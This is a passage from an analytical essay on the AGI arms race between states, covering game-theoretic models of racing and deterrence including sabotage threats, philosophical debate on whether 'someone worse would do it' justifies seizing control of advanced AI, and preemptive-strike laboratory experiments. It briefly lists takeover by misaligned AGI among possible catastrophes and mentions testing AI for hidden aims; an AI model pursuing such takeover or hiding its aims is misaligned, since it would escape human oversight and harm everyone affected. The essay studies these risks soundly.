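Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the last two numbers.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even a one in eight chance that its rival will too. The result depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, which reflects the assumption that winning the race is far worse than neither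 side racing.

In another of their examples, which is less favourable to restraint, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds one. An agreement that lowered the second probability below 10% would reverse the decision, so it matters a great deal whether each side can check what the other is doing.

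Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House volume, say AI's civilian and military uses look alike and are closely connected, so inspectors would have to see industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description seems more accurate at present, since companies build the most capable models and sell access to them, though a separate government project would be easier to distinguish.

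An advocate of preemption can partly avoid this problem by being less certain that superintelligence will be decisive. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it will be may have enough reason to want it first, but a rival with the same estimate would probably need more confidence before attacking a nuclear power. But this doubt also makes getting superintelligence first less valuable and the remaining dangers harder to justify.

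### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

In his essay for the volume, Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic test. The defender could make this even harder by using decoys and isolating its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be more difficult still.

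He gives North Korea as an example of deterrence. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

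If Fearon is right, the strongest form of premise 1 is false, and there is much less reason either to race or to attack a rival that is racing. He still thinks AGI would bring dangers, because states that feared for their deterrents would build more weapons and change how they deployed them. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

His argument can calm only leaders who accept it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. Desperate leaders sometimes start disastrous wars because doing nothing looks worse, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is nervous. He admits that a government can do little to prevent overselling, because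 companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

But Mueller does not think war is likely. Deterrence has usually worked, and AI would have to make the world seem much more dangerous before deterrence failed. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, learn what it could from American research and try to put the technology to better use.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

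Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a policy driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. They first grant the racers four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that others are racing or likely to. They later question the second and fourth. The table shows one country's payoffs at each step of their argument. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

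| Stage of the argument | Neither races | We race alone | Both race | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The argument against racing is strongest on safety research. Much of this research tests AI for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and a worrying result is useful only to a developer who is able to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Both problems weaken the claim, often made by racers, that more capable AI will help researchers make AI safe.

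Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse by the people who control AGI, preventive war, a breakdown of society after repeated disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from humans to AI. Solving alignment would not be enough to prevent the last four. Preventing them also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop however good the AI is. The winner of the race would face the same dangers as everyone else, so even a purely selfish state has reason to care about them.

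The argument is weakest in the step from these dangers to restraint. In the third row of the table, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last row changes this, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Restraint then has the higher expected value if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely cooperation is, and they are unsure whether states should attempt deterrence.

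They also take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, which is roughly the situation many advocates think they are in. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to do so. The second point is stronger because it applies even to someone who is already fairly pessimistic about the rival.

The table leaves out their point that human extinction could be worse than an adversary's dominance. If it is worse, holding back could be right even against a rival determined to race, provided that holding back reduced the risk of extinction.

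Their conclusion does not rule out every attempt to stay ahead. A country could restrict its rival's access to chips while strictly regulating its own laboratories, which is close to Amodei's position in 2026. Such a country would not be racing by their definition, though its rival might not see the difference.

### Threatening to sabotage any bid

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the danger of provoking a rival as a safeguard. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, covertly or, in the extreme, by force. Since every state would know this, none would make such a bid. The three believe states are already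 roughly in this position and should make it more stable.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of that standoff. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to attack first. In Schelling's story, this would be like telling each man to shoot if the other seemed about to reach for something.

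Mazarr also repeats objections he made earlier with two RAND colleagues. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. No obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and intelligence about a rival's laboratories would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

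Delaney takes MAIM more seriously and divides it into three claims, each conditional on the ones before:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70% likely, in Delaney's estimate).
2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works as intended. They also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Even on a fairly sympathetic assessment, MAIM has a substantial chance of producing the confrontation it is meant to prevent.

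Delaney has a reasonable answer to the problem of the missing threshold. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this uncertainty encourages caution. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show where its limits lay and leave time to negotiate. But this works only if the other side can tell a limited warning from the start of a larger attack.

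The protection might not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for large data centres, which are the easiest targets for sabotage. They add that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it, since a state that did not expect sabotage would not be deterred. They still think deterrence might be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent, because it could buy time for cooperation.

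Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, would also accept threats of force in extreme cases, but only to enforce clear safety and security standards. Agreed standards would provide the threshold that MAIM lacks. But rivals would first have to negotiate those standards, and MAIM appeals to people who doubt they can.

### Whether faster development would be safer

Kreps draws a different lesson from the security dilemma. If uncertainty causes the miscalculations, the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. Slow, opaque development prolongs that period, so faster development that rivals can observe might be safer. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

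Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy, and alert leaders to consequences they had missed. Governments and companies would run their own systems but share some methods and assumptions, so that their forecasts had something in common. She recognises that if governments trusted AGI too much, it could instead reinforce their mistakes.

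The argument is more convincing about openness than about speed. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies could see one another's test results and how much computing power each has. But a race gives everyone a reason to hide these things, and she accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival did not. Openness also would not solve the commitment problem.

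Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Competition already leads companies to cut corners, and in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. In his reading of the Cold War, which differs from Kreps's, the two superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing ideas about deterrence, holding talks and building confidence. AI could change the military situation within weeks or months, leaving little time for any of this. He fears wars that automated systems start and escalate before people can intervene, as well as deliberate attacks on a rival's AI.

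The two also expected very different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and wanting to shorten that long a period of uncertainty makes some sense. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly reduce the time available to prepare.

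Kreps argues for speed, but she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. An advocate of preemption who borrows her argument would also have to accept that openness, and would lose much of the advantage of surprise.

### Resilience instead of victory

A country could also try to make the outcome of the race matter less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. They do not propose trying to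 win the race or slow it down.

The idea draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country can absorb an attack and recover, its rival gains less by striking first, and the country has less need to attack out of fear. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement, "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep up in AI, and strengthen its infrastructure and society against attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would allow one side to dominate. If he is wrong, the promise not to attack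 would be hardest to keep when one side was about to become dominant.

Resilience costs money and may slow AI development, as Mueller points out in his earlier essay. It can also conflict with attempts to reassure a rival, because a country that makes its AI facilities as secure as possible cannot also try to show its peaceful intentions by leaving them open to attack. Delaney writes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would leave AI projects easier for rivals to monitor and disrupt, while someone who wanted the United States to win would move them underground.

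Hardening data centres is more threatening to a rival than protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems. Hardened data centres are as useful for a bid for dominance as for a peaceful programme, so a rival that had counted on being able to stop such a bid might act before the work was finished. Protecting the other systems makes a country harder to dominate without bringing it closer to dominating others.

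## Whether "someone worse would do it" justifies doing it

Even if a worse actor will take control of advanced AI unless we do, that does not by itself justify our doing so. Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse since the 1970s, usually through examples in which someone takes a morally objectionable job to keep a worse person from getting it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will continue its work without George, and that if he refuses, the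 post will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, implies that George should obviously take the job. It makes him as responsible for what the other chemist would do if he refused as for what he does himself. Williams thinks this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own acts. If opposing these weapons is central to George's life, it is absurd to expect him to put that aside because, given what other people plan to do, taking the job would produce more happiness. Williams calls this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions, and concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong.

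In another of Williams's examples, the worse alternative probably does justify a terrible act. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty die. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He does not settle what separates the two cases, but he suggests it may matter that the captives are real people in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or future victims. The people a preemptive seizure of AI is supposed to save are more like the laboratory's victims, because the harm to them lies in the future and may never happen.

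Williams also says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, a rival that seized control after we held back would have made its own choice and would bear most of the blame. Some people living under it could still object that we might have prevented its takeover, just as Williams accepts that the captives' relatives could truthfully tell Jim he might have prevented the deaths.

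Appeals to integrity do little to restrain the factions most likely to seize control. They give someone who hates what he is asked to do a reason to refuse, but a faction most deeply committed to defeating its rival could seize control without violating its integrity. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. A democracy would find the integrity objection harder to dismiss, because it would have to rule foreigners without their consent to protect government by consent.

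### Glover's doubts about the excuse

Jonathan Glover (1975) begins *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* by showing how much the excuse would permit. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or as a police force's chief torturer, so anyone who took such a job could say that refusing would have changed nothing. Most people would dismiss this at once, but Glover finds it very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

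A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, does not think this works. "Everyone" has to mean everyone in the same position, and the weapons scientist's position includes the fact that somebody equally qualified would replace him. Once the question includes that fact, the answer is the same as if we asked what happens when he alone takes the job. Ignoring how others would act can be disastrous, since a state in a nuclear standoff that did so might disarm alone and could then be annihilated. Advocates of preemption say much the same about restraint in AI, and Glover's argument supports them on this point.

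He is more hopeful that side effects can defeat the excuse. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research, which his replacement would probably not have done. His refusal makes weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who instead takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

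Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Glover calls these "spirals" and thinks people often underestimate them. An attempt to seize control of AI could start a spiral far more easily than one chemist's choice of job could, because rival factions watch each other closely.

*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) gives some experimental support to the point about respectability. The excuse that someone else would do it made participants more inclined to act selfishly, but only when no social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. There is no settled norm about how far a faction may go to win control of AI, so a public refusal might do more good there than in a field where nearly everyone already disapproves.

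A faction might also claim that the race is so large that its own part makes no difference. Glover answers a similar claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, the same as if each had stolen a whole plate. A company that adds slightly to the pressure on everyone else to hurry is likewise responsible for a share of the damage, even if nobody could detect its effect.

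Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no harm overall by taking the job. But Glover also rejects the view that people should refuse whatever the consequences. He calls this the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist who said that the lie might even dominate the world, "but not through me". Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone refuses in order to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and it breaks.

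A government would deserve this criticism if a tyranny was certain to take over the world unless it acted, and it held back merely to keep its own record clean, but not if it held back because it doubted the forecast or thought it had no right to rule the people concerned.

### What difference a replacement makes

Later writers call this "replaceability". MacAskill argues that the good or harm someone does in a job is only the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her work saves only one extra life a week. On this view, an engineer at an oil company does no extra harm if her replacement would have caused the same emissions, and she does good if she gives away much of her salary. MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract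 killing.

His favourite case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler used the profits to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Few people think he should have left to avoid being complicit.

This reasoning depends on knowing what the replacement would do. The careers charity 80,000 Hours scaled back its own earlier use of the argument in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It warned that anyone who concludes from replaceability that a job has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis, and that people well suited to a job are probably not very replaceable. The leading AI developers are presumably well suited to building AI, so if one stopped, others would carry on, but perhaps more slowly.

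Politicians often use the same argument to defend selling arms to oppressive governments, saying the buyers would otherwise get weapons elsewhere. James Christensen cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen argues that this defence often fails because the sales do leave those governments' victims worse off.

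*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* considers another defence of arms sales, that selling weapons to Saudi Arabia for its war in Yemen gave Britain enough influence to limit the unjust harm the Saudis did. People who want a careful company or country to stay at the AI frontier often hope it will have similar influence. But it is hard to claim this influence while also arguing that someone else would make the sale anyway. A threat to stop selling gives a supplier little influence if another would step in at once, so a supplier whose threat does work could also have made a difference by refusing to sell.

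Staying at the frontier is the form of preemption most like George's job, since it mainly changes who does some of the work. Taking control also changes who has power over everyone else, and a faction can't justify that merely by being better than whoever would otherwise take control.

### Better results and permission

A faction that defends taking control must show both that doing so would have better results than holding back and that it may impose its control on people who have not agreed to it. For a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, showing the first is enough to establish the second. Most other moral theories give people rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even for a good result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs.

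These theories usually allow exceptions. A lesser-evil justification is the claim that someone may infringe an innocent person's rights when doing so prevents a much greater harm. Most people accept it when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. MacAskill uses such cases to work out when a harmful career is defensible. Such a career is easiest to defend when nobody ends up worse off and everyone affected would ask for it, as with Jim. It is harder when the career changes who suffers, and harder still when harming someone is the means to the good result rather than a side effect.

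| Case | Would those harmed have suffered anyway? | Is the harm a means or a side effect? | Have they agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim shoots one captive | Yes | Means | Yes, they beg him to |
| The bystander diverts the trolley | No | Side effect | No |
| The surgeon takes the organs | No | Means | No |
| A faction takes control of AI to stop a rival | Only if the forecast about the rival is right | Means, for anyone it has to control | No, unless it asks them |

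If the rival was about to seize control, it may have little ground for complaint, because stopping it was a kind of defence. But the faction also takes power over billions of people who threatened nobody, and it needs a lesser-evil justification for that.

That justification needs a higher q, the chance that the rival will seize control if we hold back, than the claim about results. In the earlier worked example, where our control scored −2 and the rival's −10, an attempt certain to succeed had the better expected result once q passed 0.2. Suppose q is 0.25. Holding back then scores −2.5 and acting scores −2, so a consequentialist acts. But there is a 75% chance that nobody would have taken control, in which case we have put everyone under our power without preventing anything worse. Jim, by contrast, knows that the soldiers will shoot. When MacAskill says that even the worst-off people would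 ask the oil engineer to take her job, he assumes that they run no risk of losing by it, which a faction with a q of 0.25 cannot assume.

The justification also covers only what is necessary to prevent the harm. The captives asked Jim to fire one shot, which would give him no right to govern their village. Likewise, being right to stop a rival would not entitle a faction to rule afterwards. Its defenders may answer that its control has to continue because another rival could appear at any time. But then the emergency would never end, and people outside the faction would have good reason to refuse that arrangement.

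Factions usually have more time than Jim did to ask the people affected. Bostrom and colleagues' idea of giving everyone affected a vote may be impractical, and many people living under dictatorships could not answer freely. But a coalition of democracies could at least ask other democracies, and it would need a good reason not to. One possible reason is that asking would reveal the plan to the rival. The coalition might also avoid asking because it expects the others to refuse, but their refusal would be a reason not to go ahead.

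### When every faction has the same excuse

Every faction can sincerely say that it must act because a worse one will. At most one faction can be the best, so some of them must be mistaken, but that alone does not refute any particular faction's claim. After a fight, both people may honestly claim self-defence, and a court may still find that only one of them was right.

The symmetry does show that sincerity cannot justify seizing control. A rule that allowed any faction to seize control if it honestly believed itself the best would allow nearly all of them to try. A better rule would permit only a faction that really is much better than its rival, and Glover's argument about "everyone" suggests that everyone could follow this rule without doing wrong. But factions have to apply the rule using their own judgement, and the worse ones will think they qualify.

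Williams argues that a right act can set a bad precedent only for people who wrongly think their situation is the same, because people who copy it in the same situation are also acting rightly. But he adds that such confusion is real, and that anyone who weighs consequences has to count it. Even the best faction would therefore have to consider how worse factions would use its example. Glover allows that it may sometimes be right to act on a principle that one keeps secret, an idea he finds in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. This is little help to a faction whose rivals would notice the seizure and could easily work out the reasoning.

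The symmetry also affects the forecast. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Davidmanheim, 2023) describes three teams that each have a 50% chance of developing a vaccine. If each team counts only the cases in which it alone succeeds, it values its work at 12.5% of a vaccine. If all three give up because that seems too little, they lose a combined 87.5% chance of producing one. A commenter replies that the 12.5% is correct if the other teams are certain to try, but wrong if they are still deciding and reasoning in the same way, in which case the teams should talk to each other.

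Two factions can make the opposite mistake, as in the game models where each side races only because it expects the other to. From each side's point of view, "someone worse will do it" is then true only because both believe it. George's case is different, because the other chemist would take the job whatever George believed.

### What elections and courts can justify

The best reason to think the factions are in different positions is that some have institutions that others lack. A dictator can be as sincere as an elected government, but he cannot point to elections that removed his predecessors, courts that ruled against him or newspapers that exposed his mistakes. Outsiders can check for these without relying on any faction's opinion of itself. These institutions also strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument for democracy, since even someone unsure which values are right has reason to prefer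 a government that can correct its mistakes.

This is a good reason to prefer a democracy to a dictatorship if one of them is going to rule, but a weaker reason to let a democracy rule people outside it. Elections give a government authority over the people who can vote in them. Nineteenth-century Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a lively press while it ruled India without the consent of Indians. British voters could correct the mistakes that hurt them, but Indians could not. A democracy that controlled the world's most advanced AI would have the same relation to most of humanity unless it gave other people some real power over its decisions.

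Katzke and Futerman warn that the institutions might not survive the seizure either. The decision to seize control would probably bypass the institutions used to justify it. If a handful of officials made that decision in secret, they would be acting without approval from voters or review by a court. A company based in a democracy has an even weaker claim, since the public does not elect its board.

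Defenders can reply that imperfect protection is better than none, and that a democracy could make binding promises to outsiders beforehand. It might give other countries seats on the body that controls the AI, or the power to shut the AI down. This would answer much of the objection, though the democracy would be seizing less control the more real power it shared.

### Two factions with the same evidence

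An invented example tests both arguments. The Assembly believes people should choose their own rulers, and the Council believes trained experts should rule for the general good. Either could soon take control of advanced AI. They have the same evidence about each other, and they agree that the Assembly's rule would bring more freedom and more disorder than the Council's. Each is certain its own values are correct.

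Suppose at first that neither faction has elections or independent courts, and that the Assembly only promises to introduce them after it has won. Neither faction is wrong about the facts, so better intelligence would not end the dispute. One of them may be wrong about what is valuable, but each can argue this to a small country outside both factions only by repeating that its own values are right. That gives the small country little reason to submit to either one.

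Suppose the Assembly has had free elections and independent courts for a century. The Council accepts this record but doesn't think better of the Assembly for it, because it sees a government that keeps changing its policies. The small country is more impressed and agrees that the Assembly is the better faction. It scores the Assembly's control at −5 and the Council's at −10, but its own independence at 0.

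The Assembly and the small country can still disagree about what the Assembly should do. The Assembly scores its own control at −2 and the Council's at −10. If its attempt is certain to succeed, it will want to act once q passes 0.2, while the small country will want it to wait unless q is above 0.5. If the Assembly acted at a q of 0.4, it would take control of the small country for that country's own good but against its wishes, even though the two agree about the Council and about the odds.

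The Assembly could give the small country a vote on whether to act and a share in whatever control followed. This might slow the Assembly down and expose its plans, and perhaps lose it its lead. But refusing would deny the small country the right to choose its rulers. That would be inconsistent for the Assembly, though not for the Council, because the Assembly thinks itself better than the Council for respecting that right. If the Assembly had strong evidence that the Council was about to act, and no time to consult anyone, it would have an excuse much like Jim's for stopping the Council. It would still need the small country's consent to govern it afterwards.

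## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises on striking first

A faction that seizes control without consulting anyone needs strong evidence that a rival is about to do the same. Psychologists have studied what people do without such evidence, when they know only that the other side can strike. Other researchers have put officials and analysts through imagined AI crises and recorded what they recommended.

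### The preemptive strike game

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had pairs of strangers play the preemptive strike game once, at separate computers. Each player started with 500 yen and a button. If neither pressed it within 30 seconds, both kept their money. If both tried, only the first press counted. The striker paid 100 yen and the victim lost 400 yen, which nobody received.

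| Our choice | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 500 | 100 |
| Strike | 400 | 400 if we are faster, 100 if we are slower |

Both sides do best if neither strikes, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Striking makes sense only for someone who expects to be struck. If the players are equally fast, striking at someone who is also striking leaves 250 yen on average, so it pays once the other side is more than 40% likely to strike. In general, if striking costs c and being struck costs d, the threshold is

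2c / (c + d)

A player who is sure of being faster has a lower threshold, c / d, which is 25% here.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced the game in 2013 with larger sums. Players started with 1,500 yen, and a strike cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 1,000. When both players had a button, about half struck. In a second condition, only one player in each pair had a button, so that player had no attack to fear. Mifune and colleagues report that only 1 of 26 struck in that condition.

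A strike left the attacker 900 yen ahead of the victim in both conditions, so a spiteful player had the same reason to strike in each. Nearly all the strikes therefore seem to have come from fear. This matters for preemption arguments because advocates often treat a rival's hostile acts as proof of hostile aims. An observer who saw only the strikes would have taken half the players for aggressors, although most of those who struck were probably trying to protect their money.

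### Two repetitions

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and a smaller loss, 500 out of 1,000 yen (about nine US dollars). They sorted the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then paired half of them with someone from their own group and half with someone from the other. In each half, 19% of the students struck.

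An arbitrary group label did not make people more afraid of each other. The researchers think aggression between real groups depends on a shared history of wrongs and on what each group expects of the other. If so, the result offers little reassurance about the United States and China, which have many grievances and expectations about each other.

After the game, students who had struck rated how much they had worried about a faster opponent at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Only 5 of the 176 students said they would be happier with a successful strike than with mutual restraint. These answers fit the idea that fear drove the strikes, but the students gave them after learning how the game had ended, and some may have exaggerated their fear to excuse what they had done.

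A Chinese experiment gave a less clear result. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, analysed 140 university students who played with stakes in the 2013 proportions. Each player had 150 coins, striking cost 10, and the victim lost 100. Under the printed rules, the slower of two strikers loses only 10 coins, which is probably a misprint. When both players could strike, 57% did, but 32% also struck when the other player could not.

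Liu and colleagues call this consistent with the 2013 experiment. The effect is in the same direction, but strikes against a harmless opponent were about eight times as common as in 2013. If those strikes had nothing to do with fear, the threat of being struck added only about 24 percentage points to the strike rate.

The instructions may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues asked players to protect their capital and described the button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss. The instructions in the 2017 experiment did not use words such as "attack" and "defense". Chinese students facing an opponent without a button still rated their worry about being struck at 1.9 out of 10, so some may also have misunderstood the game. Even so, the evidence that people almost never strike without fear now comes mainly from 26 players in one experiment.

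The evidence on emotions is mixed too. In Liu and colleagues' data, players who reported more fear were more likely to strike, while hope had a weak effect in the opposite direction. An earlier study by Halevy, which they summarise, tested five emotions and found that only hope made a difference, by reducing strikes.

### Whether the players were right to be afraid

Readers can check from the published figures whether striking was a good decision, given how often other players struck. The thresholds below assume equally fast players.

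| Experiment | Striking pays if the other side's chance of striking exceeds | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013), first study | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013), second study | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 40% | 42% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 33% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues, both able to strike | 18% | 57% |

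In the first study of 2013, a player could expect 1,175 yen from striking and 1,000 from waiting, but striking paid more only because so many others were striking. If everyone had waited, each would have had 1,500 yen. Simunovic writes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about this research, that players had "no reasonable expectation of the other party wanting" to strike. That may be true, but it was reasonable to expect that the other party would strike, whatever they wanted.

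In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, a player who waited could expect about 904 yen and one who struck about 861. Waiting was the better choice because most people waited. Game models with two stable outcomes predict this pattern, in which fear can be a mistake in one group and sound judgement in another under nearly the same rules. Whether a faction's rival will strike therefore depends partly on what the rival expects the faction to do.

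The researchers suggest that fewer people struck in 2017 because being struck cost less. That is plausible, but the two 2013 studies produced rates of 50% and 30% with identical sums, and the first had only 32 players. A figure such as "half of people strike first" from these experiments is not a sound basis for forecasts about governments.

Overconfidence may also have contributed. In 2017, 30% of the men struck but only 5% of the women, which surprised the researchers because they had found no significant gap in 2013. One of their guesses is that the men thought they would be faster. A player certain of being faster would have had a threshold of 20% instead of 33%, so a player who wrongly believed this could have expected to nearly break even by striking when the real expected result was a loss.

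### Three people against one

Countries and companies make decisions in groups. To test whether this matters, Mifune and colleagues divided 399 students into 200 parties of one or three people, with 50 parties in each of four conditions. The members of a three-person party talked for five minutes in a soundproof room and then shared one button. Each member had 500 yen at stake.

The results did not show more strikes against groups than against individuals. The researchers had expected them to, because earlier research had found that people think groups are more aggressive. The counts below are calculated from the paper's statistical tests, since the paper shows the rates only in a chart.

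| Who decides | Who they face | Parties that struck, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 21 |
| One person | Three people | 17 |
| Three people | One person | 36 |
| Three people | Three people | 22 |

Only the groups that faced a single person struck more often than the rest. Mifune and colleagues suggest that these groups may have felt they had more to lose, since being struck would cost them 1,200 yen in total but would cost their opponent only 400. The groups may also have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike.

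That assumption would have been badly wrong, because lone players facing a group struck less often than anyone else. The groups would have earned slightly more by waiting, about 364 yen each instead of 349. The lone players, however, struck too rarely. Since 72% of the groups struck, lone players could expect 292 yen from striking and only 212 from waiting.

A powerful country might misjudge a weaker rival in the same way, by imagining how frightened it would be in the rival's place and preparing for an attack that the rival is not planning. But the researchers found this pattern while looking for a different one, and they thought of the explanations afterwards, so the experiment would need to be repeated before the result could be treated as strong evidence. The parties that struck most had just spent five minutes talking it over, which at least casts doubt on the hope that discussion calms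 people down.

### A button that disarms both sides

Liu and colleagues then added a blue button and had the same students play again. Pressing it cost each player 10 coins and stopped any further attack. The player who pressed blue lost the same amount as with the original red button, but the other player lost 90 fewer coins.

When both sides could strike, 46% of the students chose blue, the harmless option, 13% chose red and 41% chose neither. In total, 59% acted, almost the same as the 57% who had struck in the first game. Most players who felt they had to act chose the harmless option once it was available. The students had already played one round, which may have affected their choices, but the drop in red strikes is large.

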